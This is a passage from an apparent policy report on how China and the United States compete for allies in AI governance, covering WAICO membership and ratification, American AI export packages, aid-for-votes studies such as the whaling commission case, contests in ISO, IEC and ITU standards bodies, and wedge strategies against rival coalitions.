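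Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists eight later members, these five plus Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports a total of 38 members by mid-August. China now calls all 38 "founding members", so states that joined weeks later have the same title as those that signed on the first day.

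The membership list partly fits Sebenius's account. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI cooperation in the name of nine of that security grouping's ten members, and all nine have joined WAICO. India, the tenth, is in neither list. In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar signed first, and Vietnam and Brunei followed. The list alone doesn't show whether those two were following their neighbours or just needed another two weeks to complete the paperwork.

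SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that 37 WAICO members account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. But their share of the population is closer to 40 per cent according to UN figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

States that sign the agreement must still ratify or accept it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify. He said that ratifying early showed China's sincerity and commitment as initiator and host (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). He also promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

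Russia followed later that month. Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that the prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* states that both the decree and the agreement take effect on 26 November, but does not say how many ratifications the agreement needs. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO began to exist legally that day or only Russia's acceptance took effect.

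The most concrete inducement is Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. According to The Next Web, the figure comes from state media and nobody has independently confirmed it. Financial Express reports that Xi also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

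A thousand places a year is modest. If China shared them equally among 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight. If it reserved them for WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27, which could matter to a ministry with only a handful of AI specialists. But Xi made the promise to developing countries in general, and neither report lists membership as a condition. A government that expects places either way would not get more by joining. Governments may still join because they expect China to favour members when it chooses whom to train, or because they want a say in the organisation's later decisions.

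WAICO's role in standards has become less clear since the proposal. In July 2025 a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, SESEC lists its three priorities as capacity building, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN. Writing standards is not among them. Members could still come to use Chinese specifications because their officials trained on Chinese systems or their ministries bought those systems, but SESEC regards this as an open question.

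SESEC describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that implements them, and says that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance. The Russian Foreign Ministry has published the agreement, but neither SESEC nor the official Chinese and Russian announcements explain how the Council votes or how members share the costs. With majority voting, smaller members could together outvote China. A consensus rule would give every member a veto, though China could still have great influence if it paid most of the budget.

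China openly asks for little in return. It says that any state may join, and UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, thinks the real return will probably come from China using WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance and then coordinate members' positions at the UN. Basu made this forecast before the signing, and WAICO is too new for it to be tested.

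### American exports and controls

The United States mainly offers technology for sale, with government help to buy it. On 23 July 2025, three days before Li's speech, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to supply. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, argues that other countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States does not meet their demand for AI.

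The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced further details at an AI summit in India in February 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, partner countries' leading AI companies can join the American packages, so that the purchases help build those countries' own industries. New financing comes through the World Bank, the Export-Import Bank and the US agency for development finance. A technology corps within the Peace Corps will help buyers use AI in public services.

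Washington hopes to gain influence through the equipment itself, even though buyers do not have to support American positions in a standards body. Basu quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." A country that has built its public services on American chips and models would have to pay to adapt them to an incompatible standard. In the Alpha and Beta model, each such customer makes standard A more attractive, even if its government has promised nothing.

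The Biden administration had designed a more explicit exchange of chip access for security commitments. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips freely, while most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 each over several years. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

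| Offer | Who can get it | What the giver asks | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training places | Developing countries | No stated condition | Yes, by inviting fewer people |
| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone who downloads them | Compliance with the licence | No, once the user has a copy |
| American export packages | Buyers in countries that the companies choose | Purchase of American technology | Partly, through loans, updates and cloud services |
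| Chips under the cancelled rule | Close partners freely, most others up to a cap | Cooperation on controls and security for a higher cap | Yes, for future shipments |

The US government has also interrupted access to models. Financial Express reports that the government applied export controls on 12 June 2026 to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended access more widely. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 then became available again worldwide, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

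Financial Express does not report that Washington asked any government for a concession in return for restoring the models. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States uses model access to reward or punish states, but it shows that Washington could do so. Foreign customers may reach the same conclusion. The Atlantic Council describes a fear among partners that Washington could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement, and says this fear has strengthened European interest in digital sovereignty.

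Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, are by contrast safer to accept but less useful as leverage, because a Chinese threat to withdraw a model that a ministry already runs would carry little weight. China may still have some influence through the model itself. Basu warns that Chinese models might censor political content wherever people use them. The Next Web, citing figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. These figures overstate the number of users because they include repeated and automated downloads.

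### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China competed for supporters in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote. The United States led a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which had more than 120 sponsors and passed on 21 March. China led a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which had more than 140 sponsors and passed on 1 July. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding. Each government supported the other's text.

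The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 states must have sponsored both texts, and China's larger total does not mean that it had won over America's supporters. Sponsoring a text had almost no downside for these states and did not require them to choose a side. The totals are better evidence that both subjects were popular than that either government commanded a bloc.

China did more afterwards to keep its supporters together. Basu credits the Chinese resolution to a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair. But the group first met in December 2024, five months after the Assembly adopted the resolution, so it probably grew out of the resolution rather than producing it. The group includes eighty countries and UN entities and runs seminars and other events on capacity building. Zambia later signed the WAICO agreement on the first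 day. China could plausibly recruit members this way, starting with a small favour such as sponsorship, then a shared post and then membership, though one country's history cannot establish that China planned it.

### Do inducements buy votes?

Donors tend to help governments that already agree with them, so comparing how much aid countries receive with how they vote does not show whether the aid influenced their votes. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker got around part of this problem by studying the Security Council's temporary members. Ten of the Council's 15 members serve two-year terms. A country's vote suddenly becomes more valuable to the great powers when its term begins, although its location, history and general outlook have hardly changed.

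Kuziemko and Werker used data from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid each developing country received while on the UN Security Council with what it received at other times. On average, American aid rose by 59 per cent ($16 million a year) during a term, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent ($1 million a year).

They also sorted years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council, as a measure of how much its decisions mattered. In the important years, the extra aid was about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. The extra aid began around the time of a country's election and disappeared soon after its term ended. Most of the extra UN aid came through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

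Friendship with Washington is unlikely to explain the timing of the aid by itself, since these countries would have been friends in other years too. But the timing does not show that the money changed any votes. Some temporary members may have used their new prominence to ask for more, and others may have been paid to do what they already intended. In 1990 Yemen voted against the use of force in Iraq despite American warnings, and lost about $70 million in aid.

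*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. It found that American aid increased voting agreement with the United States, and that grants and general budget support had the clearest effect. It found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors or Japan. Governments can spend budget support largely as they like, whereas a training course is useful mainly to the people who attend it. China's training places therefore resemble the kinds of aid for which this evidence is weakest, though neither study covers Chinese aid or AI.

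### Recruitment to the International Whaling Commission

Supporters and opponents of whaling have recruited countries to the International Whaling Commission for decades. Any state can join, even if it has never hunted whales. Changing the catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes, not counting abstentions, while an ordinary resolution requires a simple majority.

Opponents of whaling were the first to recruit on a large scale. In 1991 *Forbes*, citing a former Greenpeace consultant, reported that campaigners had brought at least six small or poor countries into the commission between 1978 and 1982. According to this account, which Greenpeace disputed, the campaigners drafted the countries' membership papers, paid their fees and chose some of their delegates. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling.

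The proposal passed with 78.1 per cent of the vote. If six supporters had never joined, the result would have been 19 to 7, or 73.1 per cent, and the proposal would have failed. Five absences would also have defeated it. If the *Forbes* account is right, paying a few membership fees helped to change the industry's rules.

Japan began a similar effort in the 1990s. Several Caribbean, Pacific and West African states that received Japanese fisheries aid joined the commission and voted with Japan. Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, told Australian radio in 2001 that Japan had no military power to use and relied on diplomacy and aid to win support. Japan's government denied buying votes and pointed out that it also gave aid to countries that opposed whaling.

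The International Whaling Commission grew from about 40 members in 2000 to 70 in 2006. That year, Japan's side won a resolution declaring the suspension of commercial whaling unnecessary, by 33 votes to 32. Ending the suspension would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, 16 more than Japan's side had. Britain and other opponents of whaling then encouraged more European countries to join. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the following year.

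Christian Dippel, an economist, tested the link with aid in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (2015). The commission suits such a test because it has two clear voting blocs, each with rich donors, and because countries joined the blocs in different years. Dippel could so follow a country's aid as its place in the commission changed, instead of comparing friends of Japan with friends of the United States. He reports evidence that donors used aid to reward votes there. Most members have little at stake in the commission's subject, so donors can probably win their votes with unusually little aid.

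In 2011, after a British newspaper reported that some delegates were willing to sell their votes, the commission changed its rules to require governments to pay their membership fees by bank transfer from official accounts. This made it harder for someone else to pay a country's fee unnoticed, but it did not restrict aid between governments.

### Joining, voting and complying

A recruited member may still not vote as its sponsor wants. According to press reports from the whaling commission's 2005 meeting, some of Japan's expected supporters had not arrived or had lost their voting rights over unpaid fees. Dominica was one of the Caribbean states that supported Japan. Its environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in protest at that support in 2000, and in 2008 the country announced that it would abstain in future. A sponsor that wants reliable votes has to keep paying, and a change of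 government can end the arrangement.

Winning a vote does not ensure compliance, since the states that vote for a rule may not be the ones that have to obey it. The small countries that helped to suspend whaling had no whaling fleets. Norway lodged a formal objection, which the convention allows, and later resumed commercial hunting. Japan also objected, then agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. That threat did more to change Japan's legal position than the recruits' votes had, but it left a large exception, and Japan went on catching whales under permits for scientific research.

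SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities, and most countries that might join a frontier AI safety agreement are in a similar position. Voting to restrain frontier models would require little of them, because the companies that would have to change their behaviour are mainly American and Chinese. Recruiting such states could still make an agreement look more legitimate or help it pass a vote. To secure compliance, a sponsor has to offer something to the states that the agreement would constrain, preferably paying them as they carry out their commitments, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for countries phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

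The claim that donors buy support may also be wrong about the recipients, who often share the donor's aims. Caribbean governments have argued that coastal states should be free to use marine resources sustainably, and some of their citizens hunt whales. On AI, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table". President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that the organisation could become a leading institution in global AI. Xinhua, as a state news agency, had good reason to choose favourable remarks, but a government with few AI engineers has its own reasons to want training or a voice in the rules.

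Shared aims and inducements can also work together. In 2001 Lester Bird, then prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, said he saw no reason not to support Japan on whaling so long as the whales were not endangered, and acknowledged that Japanese assistance was part of the reason for doing so. Aid may have little effect on a government that strongly opposes the donor's position, but more on one that is indifferent or mildly sympathetic.

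Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed. Two months later, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement. That observation is now out of date, but Basu also thought developing countries were unlikely to agree wholesale with China's state-centred approach, and signing the agreement does not prove him wrong. A better test would compare members' votes on AI before and after they joined with those of similar countries that stayed out. Belarus and Cuba would be poor test cases because they usually side with China anyway. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya would be more informative because they also have close ties with the United States and Europe.

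## Winning votes and posts in technical standards bodies

Governments and companies also compete inside the committees that write standards. They send experts, propose projects early, take leadership posts and recruit friendly voters before a ballot. Each country still has one vote at ISO and IEC, but these tactics shape the text before the vote or change who votes.

### Sending experts and proposing first

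Because working groups proceed by consensus, a country with many experts can gain influence there by attending every meeting and offering to draft the sections that nobody else has time for. Having more experts doesn't help at the ballot, where each country has one vote.

China now takes part in more ISO committees than any major Western country. According to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), by Australia's United States Studies Centre, it was a participating member of 763 ISO committees in 2024, up from 465 two decades earlier. It also takes part in 195 of IEC's 216 committees, about as many as Germany and France. The paper cites accounts of Chinese tax credits and subsidies for companies that send experts or submit proposals. In 2024, the White House also promised incentives for taking part.

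Other members often welcome the extra staff. *China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Jo Cops, the president of IEC, called China's many experts "very beneficial", though he was speaking at a Chinese forum and the article appeared in a state-owned newspaper. In November 2025 China hosted a plenary of JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee to which SC 42 belongs. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* counts 29 Chinese experts among more than 100 delegates and credits them with promoting a new group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain.

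Proposing a project gives a country more influence than attending one. The sponsor writes the title and scope and usually supplies the first text, so everyone else begins by amending its draft. At ISO and IEC, the sponsor still has to win a ballot and find other countries willing to supply experts. China's market regulator said in September 2025 that the country had made 880 new proposals during the five-year plan that began in 2021, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "Fourteenth Five-Year Plan" period, China took the lead in formulating* (2025). The figure does not show how many of those proposals became standards.

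ITU has a lower barrier because companies can submit contributions directly to its study groups. The United States Studies Centre cites research that found Chinese companies' share of annual contributions rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. A contribution may be a complete draft or a small correction, so this share does not measure how much of the material ITU adopted was written by Chinese companies. Participants complained in a study for the US government that dozens of low-quality proposals were overwhelming ITU's groups.

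Companies need to hear about a proposal early to influence it at that stage. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli make this their central argument in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), which draws on surveys of American and European companies. A European country typically has one national standards body, which passes information between domestic industry and the international committees. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which ANSI coordinates only loosely. Büthe and Mattli found that European companies tended to learn of proposals sooner and had more success in changing them, and that technical strength did not make up for getting involved late.

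China is even more centralised. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, explains that one state agency sets strategy, approves projects and represents the country at ISO and IEC, while the industry ministry represents it at ITU. *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Regarding Technical Standard-Setting* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that no other country can put pressure on foreign governments and its own companies in this way. But ITIF also finds that China has often failed at ITU because it struggled to win genuine support and submitted weak proposals. In Büthe and Mattli's account, coordination helps because it gets companies' knowledge to the committee in time. It would be less useful if officials were choosing proposals to meet a target.

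### Holding chairs and secretariats

Secretariats, chairs and the convenors who run working groups can move a project along or let it wait. They get no extra vote, and a text they favour must still pass the ballots.

The United States Studies Centre found that China held 21 secretariats and convenorships at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, when it ranked third behind Germany and the United States. Members of the OECD, most of them rich democracies, still held 84 per cent of these posts. Other countries besides China held 4.5 per cent, which leaves about 11.5 per cent for China. The American, German and British totals have fallen, mostly since about 2015.

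China's position at IEC is weaker. It had six secretariats there in 2012, 11 in November 2021 according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*, and 15 in 2024, when Germany had 38 and the United States 27. The United States Studies Centre found that China had fewer ISO and IEC posts than either its patents or its scientific articles would predict, while Germany in particular had more. This makes it hard to call China's rise a takeover, but China is clearly gaining posts. Its experts took on 486 new convenorships in international bodies between the start of the 2021–2025 plan and September 2025, according to the regulator's figures.

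The United States holds more than 100 secretariats at ISO and its joint committees with IEC. ANSI delegates most of them to organisations in the industry concerned, according to its *U.S. Secretariats*, so few are government offices. A secretariat's nationality can also be a poor guide to who employs the committee's chair. SC 42 has an American secretariat, but when it began its work in 2018, its chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

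Another Huawei employee, Noah Luo, chairs ITU's Study Group 21. He presided over its January 2025 meeting (ITU, 2025), which ended on the day the group consented to F.748.44, the benchmark for foundation models. His vice-chair came from a South Korean research institute, and employees of two Japanese companies, KDDI and OKI, chair working parties under the group (ITU, 2026). A chair could help a Chinese draft reach the agenda, but any government that objected could still delay it.

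### Recruiting voters for Office Open XML

Microsoft's campaign for Office Open XML, the format of .docx files, used a fast-track procedure and involved a contest over who would vote. ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM supported.

Ecma International, an industry standards body, had published Microsoft's format as its own standard. In December 2006 it submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, to JTC 1 by the fast track, which lets certain partner organisations present a finished document directly as an enquiry draft. According to an ISO statement reproduced in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), JTC 1 members had one month to review the draft, and all national bodies then had five months to vote.

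A sponsor that uses the fast track skips the stage at which a working group could rewrite its text. It still needs the same majorities, though, and at the ballot it faces all at once the objections that experts might otherwise have settled over two years.

If an observer became a participating member before the ballot, its vote would also count towards the two-thirds condition. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reports that eleven countries changed their voting class at the last minute. Some people accused Microsoft of encouraging countries to do so, according to eWeek.

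Companies also joined the national committees that decide how a country votes. In Sweden 23 new companies joined, all of them Microsoft partners. The Swedish institute then annulled its committee's vote because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. eWeek reports that Rob Weir, an IBM employee who supported OpenDocument, counted 16 new members in a month on V1, the American committee reviewing the draft. Recruiting companies can be cheaper than winning over foreign governments, since a company needs only a membership fee and an interest in the outcome, but each country still has only one vote however many companies join.

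The draft failed in September 2007. Delegates revised the text at a week-long meeting in Geneva, national bodies could then change their votes, and the draft passed in March 2008.

| | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members: for, against, abstaining | 17, 15, 9 | 24, 8, 9 |
| Support among participating members voting yes or no | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| All national bodies: for, against, abstaining | 51, 18, 18 | 61, 10, 16 |
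| Votes against, of all cast | 26.1% | 14.1% |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

In 2007 the draft barely exceeded the limit on negative votes. If one opponent had abstained, exactly a quarter of the votes would have been negative, which the rules allow. The draft missed the two-thirds condition by more, since five participating members would have had to switch from no to yes. Microsoft's press release, reproduced in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007), left out the two-thirds result and emphasised that 51 countries, or 74 per cent of those voting yes or no, had supported the format.

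The eleven countries that changed their status could not save the draft in 2007. In 2008 they would have been decisive only if at least nine of them voted yes and none voted no. If all eleven had voted yes as participating members, the count without them would have been 13 to 8, or 61.9 per cent, too few to approve the draft. The earlier opponents who changed their votes mattered more. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Norway all switched from no to yes after the revision. The fast track had given them little influence over the original text, but their negative votes gave Microsoft a strong reason to accept amendments.

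Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the result. ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008 and published the standard in November.

### The defeat of WAPI

China used the same fast track for WAPI, a method of securing wireless networks, and lost heavily. WAPI was meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology and give Chinese companies a competitive edge, according to Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). Beijing had first planned to make WAPI compulsory at home. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies (Ellinger 2006), but Beijing postponed the requirement in 2004 after the US government objected.

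In October 2005 China submitted WAPI for a fast-track ballot. National bodies voted at the same time on 802.11i, the security standard of the American-based IEEE, which manufacturers already used. When voting ended in March 2006, 22 per cent of members had supported WAPI and 86 per cent had supported 802.11i, according to documents described by InformationWeek. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) gives eight votes for WAPI and 24 for 802.11i. If both sources are right, the percentages were calculated from different totals, about 36 voters for the WAPI ballot and 28 for the 802.11i ballot. On either set of figures, WAPI fell far short of the two-thirds it needed.

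Members wrote that WAPI had been developed in a relatively closed way, used some security algorithms that China had not disclosed, and appeared incompatible with existing equipment. Some also complained about intense lobbying during the five-month ballot. New Zealand's standards body supported 802.11i but thought parts of WAPI might be valuable additions later.

The Chinese group behind WAPI accused the IEEE of misleading national bodies, claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence, and blamed Intel's dominance for the defeat, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. A Chinese standards official said that other countries' diplomatic relations with the United States had influenced their votes, as NBC News' *Chinese wireless encryption system rejected* reports. Diplomacy may have influenced some votes, but 802.11i would probably have won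 without it, because a country had little to gain from a second standard that did not work with the devices its people already owned.

China kept returning to the committee over international wireless standards. In 2009 the China National Body argued that national bodies, and not only the IEEE, could revise them. In 2011 China resubmitted two proposals to replace security methods, according to Kraemer (2011). *IEEE 802/802.11 Working Group Response* (Stanley, 2022) shows that the IEEE was still answering Chinese comments on a wireless ballot in 2022. A member that loses a ballot can still object to the next draft, which gives rivals a reason to negotiate even when they have the votes.

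### Facial recognition at ITU

Chinese companies made more progress at ITU, where a draft can pass if nobody objects. In September 2017, China Telecom proposed a project on requirements for face recognition systems (ITU, *New: F.FRSReqs*, 2017). By October 2019, a group on visual surveillance was working on what was probably the same project under a longer name. The group chose a member of a Beijing university as one of its officers (ITU, 2019).

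The *Financial Times* drew wider attention to the work that December when it reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and others were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The technical purpose was to let different companies' surveillance equipment work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). But Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reported that the draft also required systems to store features such as race, skin colour and birthmarks. The draft's sponsors expected to finish it within weeks and then use ITU's quick approval procedure.

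Wouters explains in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* that ITU was attractive because governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt its standards as policy, as many lack the staff to write their own. Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, and an ITU standard that matched these products would have helped sell them.

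According to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, ITU moved the draft to its traditional approval process in March 2020. ITU uses this slower process, which gives governments a formal say, for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The group debated the draft that summer but did not reach consensus (ITU, 2020). In April 2021, 19 European states and the European Union jointly proposed ending the project (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2021). ITU also lists a British paper proposing its deletion. ITU agreed to stop work that month.

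Zhao Houlin, a Chinese national, was secretary-general of ITU throughout this dispute, but his post and the companies' head start were not enough to overcome sustained opposition from governments. In 2023, ITIF still cited the draft as a leading example of the danger at ITU, without mentioning that ITU had dropped it two years earlier.

The opponents stopped one text but did not end the group's work on video surveillance. The group had completed three other Recommendations on the subject at its 2020 meeting. A vehicle recognition project with two of the same editors was still open in September 2024, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018).

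### Do states vote as blocs?

Diplomatic alliances explain little of the voting on Office Open XML, which does not appear to have split between American and Chinese blocs. In 2007 Britain, Canada, France and Japan voted no alongside China, India and Iran, while the United States and Germany voted yes. Canada and New Zealand voted no again in 2008. The companies leading each side, Microsoft and IBM, were both American, and many national bodies were choosing between companies or judging the draft itself.

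The WAPI vote was closer to a contest between states, since the Chinese government promoted the standard and American officials had opposed making it compulsory. Even so, only eight members voted for it. Some voters may have followed the United States, but China had no large bloc of its own in JTC 1 in 2006. China has much wider economic ties now, so the vote is weak evidence about how countries would vote on an AI standard today.

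European governments did act as a bloc on facial recognition. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) offers an explanation. American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards bodies, whereas governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards in international organisations. The paper attributes this difference to the members, the subject under discussion and the kind of game they are playing, but describes the supporting analysis as preliminary. The facial-recognition draft fits this account well, because it began as the work of company engineers and failed when governments treated it as a question of privacy and human rights.

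Regional groups can also refuse to follow their most powerful member. According to ITIF, China wanted the Asian group at ITU to present New IP, a Huawei proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocol. The group could not agree, so China persuaded Malaysia to lead the effort instead, and the proposal failed. Western coordination also has gaps. The United States and the European Union set up a mechanism to share information on standards, but critics quoted by the United States Studies Centre call it little more than an agreement to exchange emails.

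Companies complicate the national totals further because a multinational can employ experts in several countries, each of whom may join the local delegation. Foreign-owned companies also held 3,333 seats, or 5.4 per cent, on China's national committees in June 2025, according to SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees*. That is too few to control a Chinese position, but enough for a foreign company to learn about a proposal early.

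Quieter forms of bloc behaviour are hard to rule out. Working groups do not vote, and ISO and IEC publish too little about members' votes and submissions for outsiders to trace patterns across many standards. A government could ask its partners to withhold comments on a draft, and no public record would show it. The best available evidence comes from participants. In a study the US government commissioned at Congress's request, American industry judged in 2022 that ISO and IEC had robust safeguards and that Chinese state-backed participants had gained little effective influence despite their growing activity. The study described ITU as more vulnerable. American companies had no obvious reason to play down Chinese influence, although they may have feared that Washington would respond by intervening in the standards bodies.

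Winning a vote may not change what people use. Microsoft's Office 2007 was already saving files in Office Open XML before ISO approved the format. The revisions that won over opponents included a stricter version, which Office could not save until its 2013 edition and still does not use by default. WAPI, by contrast, lost its ballot but still spread in China, where from 2009 the government approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. ITU adopted a standard in 2012 for inspecting the contents of internet traffic, but ITIF says it is unclear who uses it. A state that wins a ballot on an AI testing standard would still have to persuade developers, buyers or regulators to adopt the test.

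## Splitting a rival coalition with selective offers, threats and exclusivity demands

Governments also try to win over a rival's supporters outside the standards bodies, by giving them a reason to leave its coalition or never join. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted an exclusivity demand, a letter telling partners that they could not belong both to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and to a competing initiative such as China's WAICO. Washington does not appear to have sent the letter, but two older American campaigns, over farm trade and war crimes trials, give some idea of what might happen if it did.

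### Accommodation and coercion

In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), Timothy Crawford, a political scientist at Boston College, defines a wedge strategy as a state's attempt to prevent, break up or weaken a threatening or blocking alliance at an acceptable cost. The state targets one of its rival's actual or likely partners. It may hope the target will change sides, but it can often settle for a target that stays neutral, or that stays in the rival coalition and does little.

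A state trying to split a rival coalition can accommodate a target member with concessions and rewards, or coerce it with threats and penalties. Crawford argues that accommodation is more likely than coercion to have a significant effect, provided it is selective. A state that made the same concessions to its main rival would give the target no reason to leave the coalition.

Crawford's successful example is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939. Hitler offered Stalin a share of eastern Europe, and Stalin stayed out of a coalition with Britain and France, which could not match the offer without giving away countries they hoped to protect. Britain had less success with Italy. It recognised the Italian conquest of Ethiopia in 1938, but Mussolini signed an alliance with Hitler the following year. Italy also wanted French territory, which France refused to give up. In a later book, *The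 Power to Divide* (2021), Crawford examines eight cases from the period of the two world wars and concludes that accommodation works best when the offer is credible, and that a state's own allies can obstruct it.

Coercion is more likely to unite the rivals. A threatened state needs protection, and the rival coalition is an obvious source. A government that gives in publicly may also lose support at home. But pressure can work if the rival coalition cannot or will not make up the target's losses. In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis describes American officials in the 1950s who hoped that pressure on China would make it demand more help than the Soviet Union was prepared to give. The two countries did fall out around 1960, but they also disagreed over ideology, nuclear weapons and the leadership of the communist world, so it is hard to say how much the pressure contributed.

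The poorer record of coercion may partly reflect its use in harder cases, when states have little to offer. Yasuhiro Izumikawa argues in *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013) that the choice between coercion and reward depends largely on a state's ability to reward the target.

An exclusivity demand combines a reward with a threat. Suppose a state values membership of an American grouping at 6 and of a Chinese one at 4. If it can join both, it gets 10. If Washington demands exclusivity, the state keeps only the American membership, and Washington has detached it from the Chinese grouping without offering it anything more. If the values are reversed, the same demand makes the state leave the American grouping. A government that makes the same demand of dozens of countries will probably encounter states of both kinds.

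### The price of blocking a rival body

*Divide and Conquer* (2010), by the legal scholars Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule, uses game theory to explain how one actor can exploit the difficulty that several others have in cooperating, even though cooperation would benefit them. The actor can keep them from communicating, encourage mistrust among them, or make some of them a better offer than the rest.

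Economists have studied the same tactic in exclusive contracts, where an established seller pays customers to promise not to buy from a newcomer. If the newcomer needs many customers to cover its costs, enough of these promises will keep it out of the market. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley argued in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that customers may sign for far less than they lose by giving up a cheaper supplier, because each signature mainly hurts the other customers. They were answering sceptics who thought customers would demand full compensation, making the scheme too expensive. In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended the argument, and analysed the case in which the seller approaches customers one after another.

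The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose a rival body needs at least two of three states to function and would give each member a benefit worth 10. A sponsor that wants to block it offers to pay states for a binding promise not to join, and needs only two of them to accept.

| How the states respond | What blocking costs the sponsor |
|---|---|
| Each expects the other two to sign | Almost nothing |
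| They act together | 20 |
| They act together and can pay one another | 30 |
| The sponsor approaches them in turn and values blocking at 25 | Almost nothing |
| The sponsor approaches them in turn and values blocking at 15 | 10 |

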